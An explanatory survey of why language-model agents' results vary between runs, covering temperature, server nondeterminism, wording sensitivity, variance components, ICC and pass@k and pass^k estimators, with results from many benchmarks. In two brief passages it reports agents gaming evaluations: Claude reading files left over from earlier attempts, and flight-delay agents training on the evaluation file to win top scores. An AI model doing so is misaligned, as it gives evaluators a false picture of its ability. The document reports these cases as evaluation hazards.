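# Sampling randomness and input sensitivity in measuring the reliability of language model agents

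## Four reasons an agent's results vary

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a software bug or filing an expense claim. An agent given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. People who build and test agents often call this unpredictability, but it has at least four causes: chance in how a model produces text, small differences in the arithmetic of the computers that run it, sensitivity to the phrasing of a request, and tasks that are too hard for the agent. Each needs a different remedy, and the common practice of running every task once and reporting the share of successes cannot distinguish between these causes.

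### From tokens to runs

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the draws spread over the possible tokens. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a token that leads the agent to open a settings file, and 0.4 to one that leads it to open a test file, then at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the agent opens the test file in about four runs out of ten. At a temperature of zero it never does, because the software always takes the most likely token. In practice, output can still vary between runs at temperature zero, although in theory it should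 not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a scaffold, a program that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the actions it requests, and feeds back the results in a loop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) likewise define an agent as a pair of one model and one scaffold. The choice of scaffold affects the score. In their experiments, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks in one scaffold and 34.4% in another at the same temperature.

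A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task under one wording of the request. At each step, the model receives the record of everything that has happened so far and produces a response, which may include a tool call. The environment (a file system, a website, a database) returns a result, which the scaffold adds to the record. The full sequence of model outputs and tool responses is the run's trajectory. Because every step takes the whole earlier record as input, one different token near the beginning can change the rest of the run. Terms vary between research groups. Anthropic's guide, for example, uses "trial" for run, "transcript" for trajectory and "harness" for scaffold.

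A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks together with a grader, the procedure that decides whether a run succeeded. SWE-Bench-Verified, which Bjarnason and colleagues used, has 500 tasks. Each asks the agent to resolve a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the repaired code. A good grader checks the state of the world after the run. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message announces a successful booking, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

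The quantity that matters most for reliability is the success probability, the chance that a run succeeds for a given agent, task and wording. A single run only succeeds or fails, so it takes repeated runs to tell a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.5. Pass@1 is the chance that one run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. When p is 0.5 and k is 5, pass@k is 97% and pass^k is 3%, so the same agent can look nearly perfect or nearly useless on the same task, depending on which of the two an evaluator reports.

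An agent's score can vary widely between runs of the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web-based business software, awards partial credit between 0 and 1. On one expense-reimbursement task, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao scored 0.10 on all three of its runs, which *SaaS-Bench* interprets as a deterministic failure rather than chance. That may well be right, but three runs are weak evidence for it, because an agent that reaches a good score in 30% of runs would still fall short on all three about a third of the time.

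### The four sources and some further ones

Sampling randomness is variation between runs caused by drawing tokens at random from the model's probabilities. It is intentional, and an evaluator can reduce it or turn it off with the temperature setting.

Serving nondeterminism is variation in the outputs for identical requests that comes from the computers running the model. Thinking Machines traces it mainly to load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic. A different batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost tied for most likely, a tiny difference is enough to swap them.

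Wording sensitivity is a change in success probability between equivalent wordings of the same task, where two wordings are equivalent if they ask for the same result. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) gives the example of "What's the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" By its criterion, a model handles wording well if it produces the same distribution of responses to every prompt with the same intent. One success under one wording and one failure under another is by itself no evidence of wording sensitivity, because the agent might also have succeeded once and failed once on two runs of a single wording. The comparison therefore needs a repeat baseline, which is how often the model gives the same result when it gets the identical request again.

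A capability limit is a task on which the success probability stays at or near zero under every reasonable wording and setting. The definition is strict because a faulty test can also cause a long run of failures. Anthropic warns that with the strongest models, a 0% success rate over many runs usually points to a broken task. Its example is CORE-Bench, on which its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The grader had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that no agent could reproduce exactly. With these problems fixed and a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. The gain reflects both a better test and a better agent, but most of the original failures were not limits of the model.

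Results also vary for reasons beyond these four. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) finds room for variation in nearly every part of an evaluation, including ambiguous task descriptions, outside services that respond slowly or limit requests, rules for retries and timeouts, and graders that rely on approximate matching. In the paper's own experiments, a language model judged the answers and runs longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow server or an inconsistent judge would make the agent look inconsistent. Benchmarks for customer-service agents add another source of sampling randomness, a second language model that plays the customer. Environments can also link runs that should be independent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining files left over from earlier attempts, and a shortage of memory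 can make several runs fail together for a reason unrelated to the agent. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k above do not hold for linked runs.

### One agent, four tasks

A small invented example makes the main differences easy to see. An agent faces four tasks, each under two equivalent wordings, with these success probabilities:

| Task | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
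| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an evaluator uses both wordings equally often, the agent scores 50% on average. It reliably solves task A. On task B, each run has a 50% chance of success under either wording. Sampling randomness would produce this pattern, but so would serving nondeterminism. On task C, the agent always succeeds under wording 1 and always fails under wording 2, so the outcome depends only on the wording. The failures on task D reflect a capability limit, provided that the two wordings represent all reasonable ones and the task itself is sound.

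Retrying helps with task B, where two runs raise the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%, and five runs raise it to 97%. Rewording B helps no more than retrying it. On task C, retrying with wording 2 doesn't help, however many times it is done, but rewording the prompt once fixes the problem. Neither retrying nor rewording helps with task D, which needs a better model, a better scaffold or a human.

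The difference also affects the overall score. Suppose the user can run each task twice and can recognise a success. If both runs use the same randomly chosen wording, the agent solves 56% of the tasks on average. With one run under each wording, it solves 69%, because changing the wording ensures that C is solved and still gives B a second try. As the user adds runs, the same-wording strategy levels off at 62.5% and the mixed one at 75%.

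Real agents show gaps of this kind. DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold where it solved 34.4% of tasks on a single run, solved 52.9% at least once in five runs and only 15.5% all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues kept the wording of each task constant, so a good part of that benchmark must consist of tasks between A and D, where the success probability under the given wording is well away from 0 and 1. Identical repeats, however many, cannot show how many of the tasks that failed all five times are like D and how many are like C under its bad wording.

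### Dividing the variance

Statisticians have a standard way to divide up variation like this. The variance of a set of results is the average squared distance from their mean. For a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, it equals p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. The law of total variance holds that if results fall into groups, their total variance equals the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within groups. Grouping runs by wording, and wordings by task, means applying the law twice, and gives three parts:

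Var(Y) = Var[E(Y | T)] + E[Var(E(Y | T, W) | T)] + E[Var(Y | T, W)]

Here Y is the result of a run, T is the task, W is the wording, and E is an average. The first term is the variance between tasks, after averaging over wordings and runs. The second is the variance between wordings of the same task, after averaging over runs. The third is the variance between runs of the same wording. Each term is called a variance component.

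In the example the task averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, so A and D each lie 0.5 away from it, and the variance between tasks is (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125. The other two components come from single tasks:

| Task | Variance between its wordings | Variance between runs of one wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

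The sum is 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.25, the total variance for an agent that scores 50%. Half of the variance is between tasks, a quarter is due to wording, and a quarter is due to chance.

The components do not match the four sources one to one. Sampling randomness and serving nondeterminism both add to the variance between runs, and separating them requires further runs at temperature zero. A changing environment or an inconsistent grader usually adds to it as well. Capability limits are even harder to see, because the variance between tasks measures only how much tasks differ. In the example, tasks A and D contribute equally to it, and an agent facing four tasks like D would have zero variance in every component. Finding a capability limit requires looking at the success probabilities themselves.

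Many evaluations divide the variation into only two parts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total into data variance, which comes from questions of different difficulty, and prediction variance, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. In this scheme, prompt formatting is a possible source of additional prediction noise, so wording has no component of its own. Even a two-part split can show differences that an average score hides. NIST's *New Report*, a summary that the US standards agency published in February 2026, describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%: word problems about small tables of data, and judgements about whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each single table problem than on each logic problem, but the table problems differed more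 from one another.

Variance between tasks matters when a benchmark score is used to predict how an agent will do on other tasks, such as next month's, because the score depends partly on which tasks happened to be included. Someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark can ignore this source of variance. NIST distinguishes the two cases as accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

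### Why one run per wording is not enough

Running each wording of a task only once can make randomness look like sensitivity to wording. If task B is run once under each of its two wordings, four pairs of results are equally likely. Two successes make B look like A, and two failures make it look like D. One success and one failure make it look like C, or like C with the good and bad wordings exchanged. So half the time an evaluator will diagnose wording sensitivity in B, where wording has no effect. Ten runs of each wording would distinguish B from C. C gives ten successes with the good wording and none with the bad, while B gives about five with each and would match C's pattern about once in a million such tests.

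The same confusion affects the variance components. For simplicity, suppose each task has many wordings, half of which behave like wording 1 and half like wording 2, and the agent runs once under each. The agent succeeds under half of the wordings on task C, and also on task B, though on B this is luck. The variance is 0.25 within each of these tasks and 0 within A and D, so the average is 0.125. An evaluator who attributes all of it to wording gets double the true figure of 0.0625. No calculation can separate the last two terms of the formula, because the data contain no two runs that share a wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used one run per question and wording, and therefore treats its estimate of the wording component as an upper bound.

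Repeated runs gradually reduce the problem. If the agent makes r runs under each wording, the variance between the wordings' mean scores within a task will on average be 0.0625 + 0.0625/r, where the first term is the true wording component and the second is leftover noise. That is 0.125 with one run, 0.075 with five and 0.065 with 25. With at least two runs per wording, the evaluator can also estimate the noise from the disagreement between repeats and subtract it. Kunievsky and Evans did this, using ten paraphrases of each question, 25 responses to every prompt and an analysis of variance to correct for the finite sample. They divide the variance of a model's numerical answers into shares due to intent, phrasing and a residual, which sum to one. They acknowledge that the residual combines sampling randomness, the model's uncertainty about the answer and the openness of tasks that have no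 single right answer, and that repeating the prompt does not separate these.

The opposite approach, many runs under a single wording, has a drawback that is easier to overlook. Suppose the evaluator uses only wording 1. The success probabilities are then 1, 0.5, 1 and 0, the score is 62.5%, and the variance between tasks is 0.172 instead of 0.125. Task C now counts as mastered. Educational testing met this problem long ago with essay exams, where a pupil's mark depends on the topic and on who reads the essay. The textbook chapter *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) explains that if the same raters mark every version of an exam, the variance that comes from particular raters favouring particular pupils is counted as variance in the pupils' "true" scores. The exam then looks more reliable, but only because it no longer supports claims about the marks other raters would have given.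 Similarly, a benchmark with one wording per task can show how consistent an agent is under that wording, but not how consistent it is for users who phrase the task differently.

### Intraclass correlation

A single number often summarises the split. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of total variation that lies between tasks and not between runs of the same task:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

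The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 when every task either always succeeds or always fails. It is 0 when the agent has the same success probability on every task, strictly between 0 and 1, so all the variation is due to chance. Mustahsan and colleagues, who adopted the measure from psychology and medicine, illustrate it with two evaluations that have the same accuracy, 73%, but ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. For pass-or-fail results, accuracy determines the total variance, which here is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197. The part within tasks, which reflects the agent's inconsistency, is about 0.067 in the evaluation with the higher ICC and 0.138, about twice as much, in the other.

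The four-task agent has an ICC of 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5 if its runs are spread over both wordings, and 0.172 / 0.234, or about 0.73, if they all use wording 1. The difference comes entirely from the design of the test, so an ICC is hard to interpret without knowing whether the repeated runs varied the wording.

An ICC is also a share of the total variance, so it can mislead when that total is small. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, Mustahsan and colleagues gave two agents 64 runs per question. GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 with web search had 44.2% and 0.629. They conclude that single-run results for GPT-4o are essentially unreliable, since about 70% of the variance is chance. But at 6.6% accuracy there is very little variance to divide. The accuracies and ICCs imply a variance within questions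 of roughly 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. A prediction that GPT-4o will fail a given run on these questions would be right more than nine times out of ten. The low ICC shows that GPT-4o's rare successes owe much to luck, but it doesn't make GPT-4o harder to predict than GPT-5.

### A component is not a shift in the average

A variance component describes how results scatter around an average, while changing a setting can move the average itself. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether more data would reduce the error. Tasks, wordings and repeated runs are samples from a larger supply, so their contribution to the error shrinks as an evaluator averages over more of them. Temperature, the choice of model and the scoring method are fixed choices. A million runs at temperature zero give a very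 exact score for that setting but no information about the score at any other, so it makes sense to report how the result changes with the setting.

Temperature can affect both an agent's expected score and the noise around it, and it is where people most often confuse the two. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview ten times through all 500 tasks at each of two temperatures, in the simpler of their two scaffolds. At a temperature of 1 it solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points between runs of the benchmark. At zero it solved 20.4%, with the same standard deviation. For another model, Devstral-2, going from 0.2 to zero barely changed the average, so there is no general rule for whether the average will shift or by how much. Wang therefore separates methods that reduce noise without changing the expected score, such as averaging over many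 runs, from those that change it, such as lowering the temperature.

If setting the temperature to zero made the output perfectly repeatable, which it doesn't on real servers, the agent would follow the same path every time it ran a given wording of task B, and that path would either succeed or fail. If it failed under both wordings, the variance between runs would drop to zero and the score would fall from 50% to 37.5%. B would then be indistinguishable from D, even though the agent solved B half the time at the old setting.

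Wordings can produce both kinds of effect at once. In the example, the agent scores 62.5% under wording 1 and 37.5% under wording 2, a 25-point shift that any comparison of averages would reveal. If we replace B with the reverse of C, a task that fails under wording 1 and succeeds under wording 2, the agent scores 50% under both wordings. But the variance between wordings doubles to 0.125, because half of the tasks now switch completely between success and failure when the wording changes. An evaluator who compares only the two averages will conclude that wording makes no difference to this agent.

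## Random sampling and variation between identical runs

Two runs of an agent on the same task, with the same wording and settings, usually differ because of sampling randomness. How much this changes the result depends on the agent and the task. Measured effects range from almost none to making the result nearly as unpredictable as a coin flip.

### How temperature turns scores into probabilities

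For each possible next token, a language model computes a score, which can be any number. The software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + …]

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only three, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
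|---|---|---|---|
| "search" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| "open" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| "ask" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities. "Search" is 2.7 times as likely as "open" at a temperature of 1, and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

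Even a small chance of picking a less likely token at each step adds up over a long text. If the likeliest token has a 99% probability at every step, the probability that a run picks it 100 times in a row is 37%, and 1,000 times in a row about 1 in 23,000. Agents often write many thousands of tokens, so at ordinary temperatures two runs almost never match word for word.

### Why one token matters more to an agent

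If two runs sample different tokens, a chatbot may only phrase the same fact differently, but an agent may open a different file. The contents of that file become part of the input to every later step, so the two runs work with different information from then on.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning then continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. The first run looked only in a single file, based on an assumed location, and later inserted its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Both runs used temperature zero, so numerical differences on the servers probably caused them to diverge,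 but a random draw can have the same effect. The example does not prove that token 94 decided the outcome, since the runs continued to differ after it. Testing that would require many continuations from each of the two 94-token openings.

Many differences between runs are harmless. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, ten times each at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. The order in which agents called the tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, where 1 means identical. The arguments passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less similar, at 0.69, and the final messages were identical less than 5% of the time. Only the tool order had a clear link to success. Agents succeeded in 90% of runs where the order was stable and 61%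 where it was not, while variation in the arguments had no significant relationship with success.

In the same experiment, 60% of first differences appeared in the first two steps. This is less surprising given that even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

An agent that usually succeeds at a task can still be unlikely to succeed every time. If its success probability is 0.9 and runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all ten runs (pass^10) is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, while the chance that it succeeds at least once (pass@10) is almost 1.

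In a real test, the evaluator does not know the agent's success probability and has only a count of successes. Raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average. If an agent with a true success probability of 0.9 gets ten runs, its observed rate will sometimes be 1 and sometimes 0.8, and the high results raise the tenth power more than the low ones lower it. The average estimate of pass^10 is 0.51, while the true value is 0.35.

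The standard estimators avoid this bias. If c out of n runs succeeded, they are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas cover every set of k runs from the n observed. Pass@k is the share of sets with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with only successes. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, 126 of the 252 sets leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.5.

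As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, the estimator uses sets of completed runs to estimate the probability that k future, independent attempts will all succeed. It is correct on average but can be very noisy on a single task. If n and k are both 10, the estimate of pass^10 is always either 0 or 1, so it is informative only when averaged over many tasks.

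That average depends on how success is spread over the tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work, gives pass^k over eight runs for 11 models, including these four:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

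Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash score about equally well on a single run, but Gemini solved about 18% of the tasks in all eight runs, while Kimi solved almost none that consistently. Multiplying an overall score by itself would not reveal this difference, because it assumes that every task is equally likely to be solved. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 (the share of tasks solved in all eight runs) would be 5%, but it was actually 44%.

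### 60,000 runs of coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench-Verified. They tested three models in two scaffolds, once at the temperature that each model's developers suggest and once at zero, and ran each of these 12 configurations ten times through all 500 tasks. One scaffold, nano-agent, is their own minimal program. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained in it. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between the ten runs in brackets:

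| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |

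The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its suggested temperature scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, and a single run could have produced either score. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A new agent that beats an old one by two or three points, with one run each, may therefore be no better.

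Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation stayed the same for DeepSWE-preview and rose for the other two models in both scaffolds. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter, so the individual increases mean little, but none of the results show the decrease people expect.

DeepSWE-preview's average score did change, falling by 11 points in nano-agent and by 15 in R2E-Gym. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. The scores alone cannot show whether sampling leads it to better solutions or only gets it out of dead ends.

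Runs diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at a temperature of 1 and token 56 at zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at a temperature of 1 and token 32 at zero. Bjarnason and colleagues expect early differences to lead to further differences, so they expect longer tasks to show more variation, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths.

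Evidence on long tasks is mixed. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that require a series of requests to online services. The models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of chains of 20 subtasks, excluding chains that no model passed. Success fell with length, but across all the 20-subtask chains it was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the subtasks' pass rates, which is the rate expected if subtasks failed independently. This may be partly because few subtasks depended on earlier ones, so an efficient agent could skip some of the work.

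Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much chance could change the results of five runs. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 was 37 percentage points for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym and 27 points for Devstral-2 in nano-agent (76.2% versus 49.1%). Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero gained the most from retrying, rising from 35% with one run to about 60% with five. The same model solved more than that in a single run in nano-agent, so many of its failures in R2E-Gym probably reflect a poor fit between model and scaffold.

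### How a stable average hides unstable tasks

A benchmark score can move by only 1.5 points between runs even when pass@5 and pass^5 differ by 37 points, because lucky and unlucky results on different tasks cancel out. If runs on different tasks are independent, the variance of the benchmark score equals the average within-task variance divided by the number of tasks.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, this gives a variance within tasks of 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11. The variance would be the same if the agent had a 50% chance of solving each of 45% of the tasks and always solved or always failed the rest. With 5,000 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation of the score would shrink to about 0.5 points, though each task would be as unpredictable as before.

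*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows the same contrast. Over five runs, the model GLM-5.1 had an average quality score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The agent passed the formal checks every time on 15 of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. The quality score also includes a judge's ratings, which help to steady it, but a user with one of those 16 problems would still find the agent inconsistent.

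The grader can also add noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated full runs of GPT-5.4 three times and found a standard deviation of 1.2 points in the success rate. When the same language-model judge graded one fixed set of GPT-5.4 trajectories three times, the standard deviation was still 0.95 points. The two tests used different configurations, and three repeats give only a rough estimate, but the two kinds of noise appear similar in size.

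### The same coding task, 52 times

A benchmark average reveals little about how much results vary on a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this variation by repeating one task. The agent had to improve a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw. The original program scored 0.7148.

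One study ran three coding scaffolds with two models each, 52 times per combination. The average scores of the six combinations spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same combination. Retraining the same finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation between runs came from differences in the programs the agents wrote. Runs that used more computing time tended to score higher, but the extra time may not have caused the improvement.

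Variation between identical runs makes small comparisons unreliable. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared scaffolds that used the same model, averaging three runs of each, the weaker scaffold came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Over about 150 runs of each model, GLM-5.3 clearly outperformed the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, but the smaller model would still win 28% of comparisons between single runs. These results all come from one task, and the effects may be larger or smaller on other tasks.

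### Do stronger models vary less?

Repeated runs must nearly always agree on tasks that a model has nearly mastered, because the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), approaches zero as the success probability p approaches 1. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work, using the model's low reasoning setting. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. Allowing five attempts instead of one therefore raised the success rate only from 87.2% (pass@1) to 88.0% (pass@5). These counts imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.93.

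The agent's results were stable because it could reach the right outcome in several ways. On one task, cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, it succeeded every time but took from two to seven batches of actions.

The same model was much less stable on harder work. In *FinancialAuditBench*, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 44% on a single run but 13% when all eight runs had to succeed. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), in which agents reconstruct electronic circuits from experiments, ran it twice on each of 18 tasks. Its scores on the two runs differed by 15 percentage points on average, or by 11 when it received guidance about the circuit's function. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max differed little between runs, but only because they were near zero on both. Agents are predictable on tasks that are very easy or far too hard for them, and the tasks on which they are unpredictable get harder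 as models improve.

The intraclass correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues measured are consistent with this. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on all three levels of GAIA and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. Both models had web search and ran 64 times on each question. The last column gives the within-question variance derived from their figures.

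| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.06 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.06 |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.09 |

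On GAIA, GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o at every level, which Mustahsan and colleagues take as evidence that it is more reliable as well as more capable. But the variance within questions fell only at level 1. At level 3 it roughly doubled, because GPT-5 sometimes solved questions that GPT-4o almost always failed. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate but less consistent by both measures. Its ICC was the lowest of any model set-up they tested on FRAMES; six others had ICCs between 0.62 and 0.71.

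Models with similar single-run scores can differ in reliability. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 66.5% on one run to 47.5% on all 20 (pass^20), while Kimi K3's fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. The real drops are probably steeper, because Li, Ko and colleagues calculated pass^20 by raising observed success rates to the 20th power. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst of the 19 models was seven percentage points for tasks solved at least once in five runs and 44 points for tasks solved all five times.

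Stronger models are often more reliable in this sense, but there are exceptions. Across 8,000 runs of four models in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent. In Yagubyan's study, however, the small GPT-4.1-mini chose its tools about as consistently as the larger GPT-4.1. On the audit tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 64% of its single-run score over eight runs, the same share as Claude Opus 5.5, although its single-run score was far lower.

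### When variation is useful

Variation between runs becomes an advantage if someone can tell good results from bad ones. In the flight-delay study, making three attempts and keeping the best program that followed the task's rules raised the median score by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt, nearly as much as switching to the larger model. Most of the benefit of extra attempts came from avoiding bad runs. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile score by 0.024 and the 95th by only 0.008.

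Retrying matters most when success depends on a rare idea. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of several scientific machine-learning problems. Improvements from routine engineering, such as using a stronger base model, appeared in nearly every run. On one problem, PFDelta, progress required an unobvious change to the training objective, which the agent found in two of the four runs. If each run has a 50% chance of finding it, all four runs would miss it only about 6% of the time.

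The benefit depends on how good the check is. Suppose an agent is right on 20% of its runs, and a test accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. If the user keeps trying until the test accepts an answer, that answer will be right only 71% of the time, and allowing more tries will not raise this figure. In the flight-delay study, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on how to use the data, for example by training on the evaluation file, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. A user who kept the top-scoring run would tend to pick one that broke the rules, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reject rule-breaking attempts before comparing the rest.

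Agreement between runs can sometimes be used in place of checking the answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agents were more often right on questions where their runs followed the same few sequences of actions. But easy questions explain part of this relationship, and on hard questions it reversed for three of the four models. When the agents behaved consistently and were marked wrong, about 30% of the answers were correct but phrased differently, and the other 70% were errors that the agents repeated from run to run.

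A high pass@k can also encourage developers to train a model further so that it succeeds more often on the first try. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that pass@k describes only the current model and does not predict or limit how well the model will do after further training.

Retrying also requires that a failed attempt does no lasting damage. A coding agent can discard a bad program and start again. Li and colleagues tested agents on business tasks and reset the test environment before each attempt. The small model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, but only 11% in all 20. Many failed runs ended normally after the agent had changed records. In a real company, those changes would remain when the agent tried again, so a customer might already have received the wrong refund.

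## Why outputs can differ at temperature zero

On most servers, identical requests produce different text even at temperature zero, because of a chain of small effects that starts with rounding.

### From rounding to different text

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which lies between 1 and 1.0078 and rounds to 1.0078, the closer of the two. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

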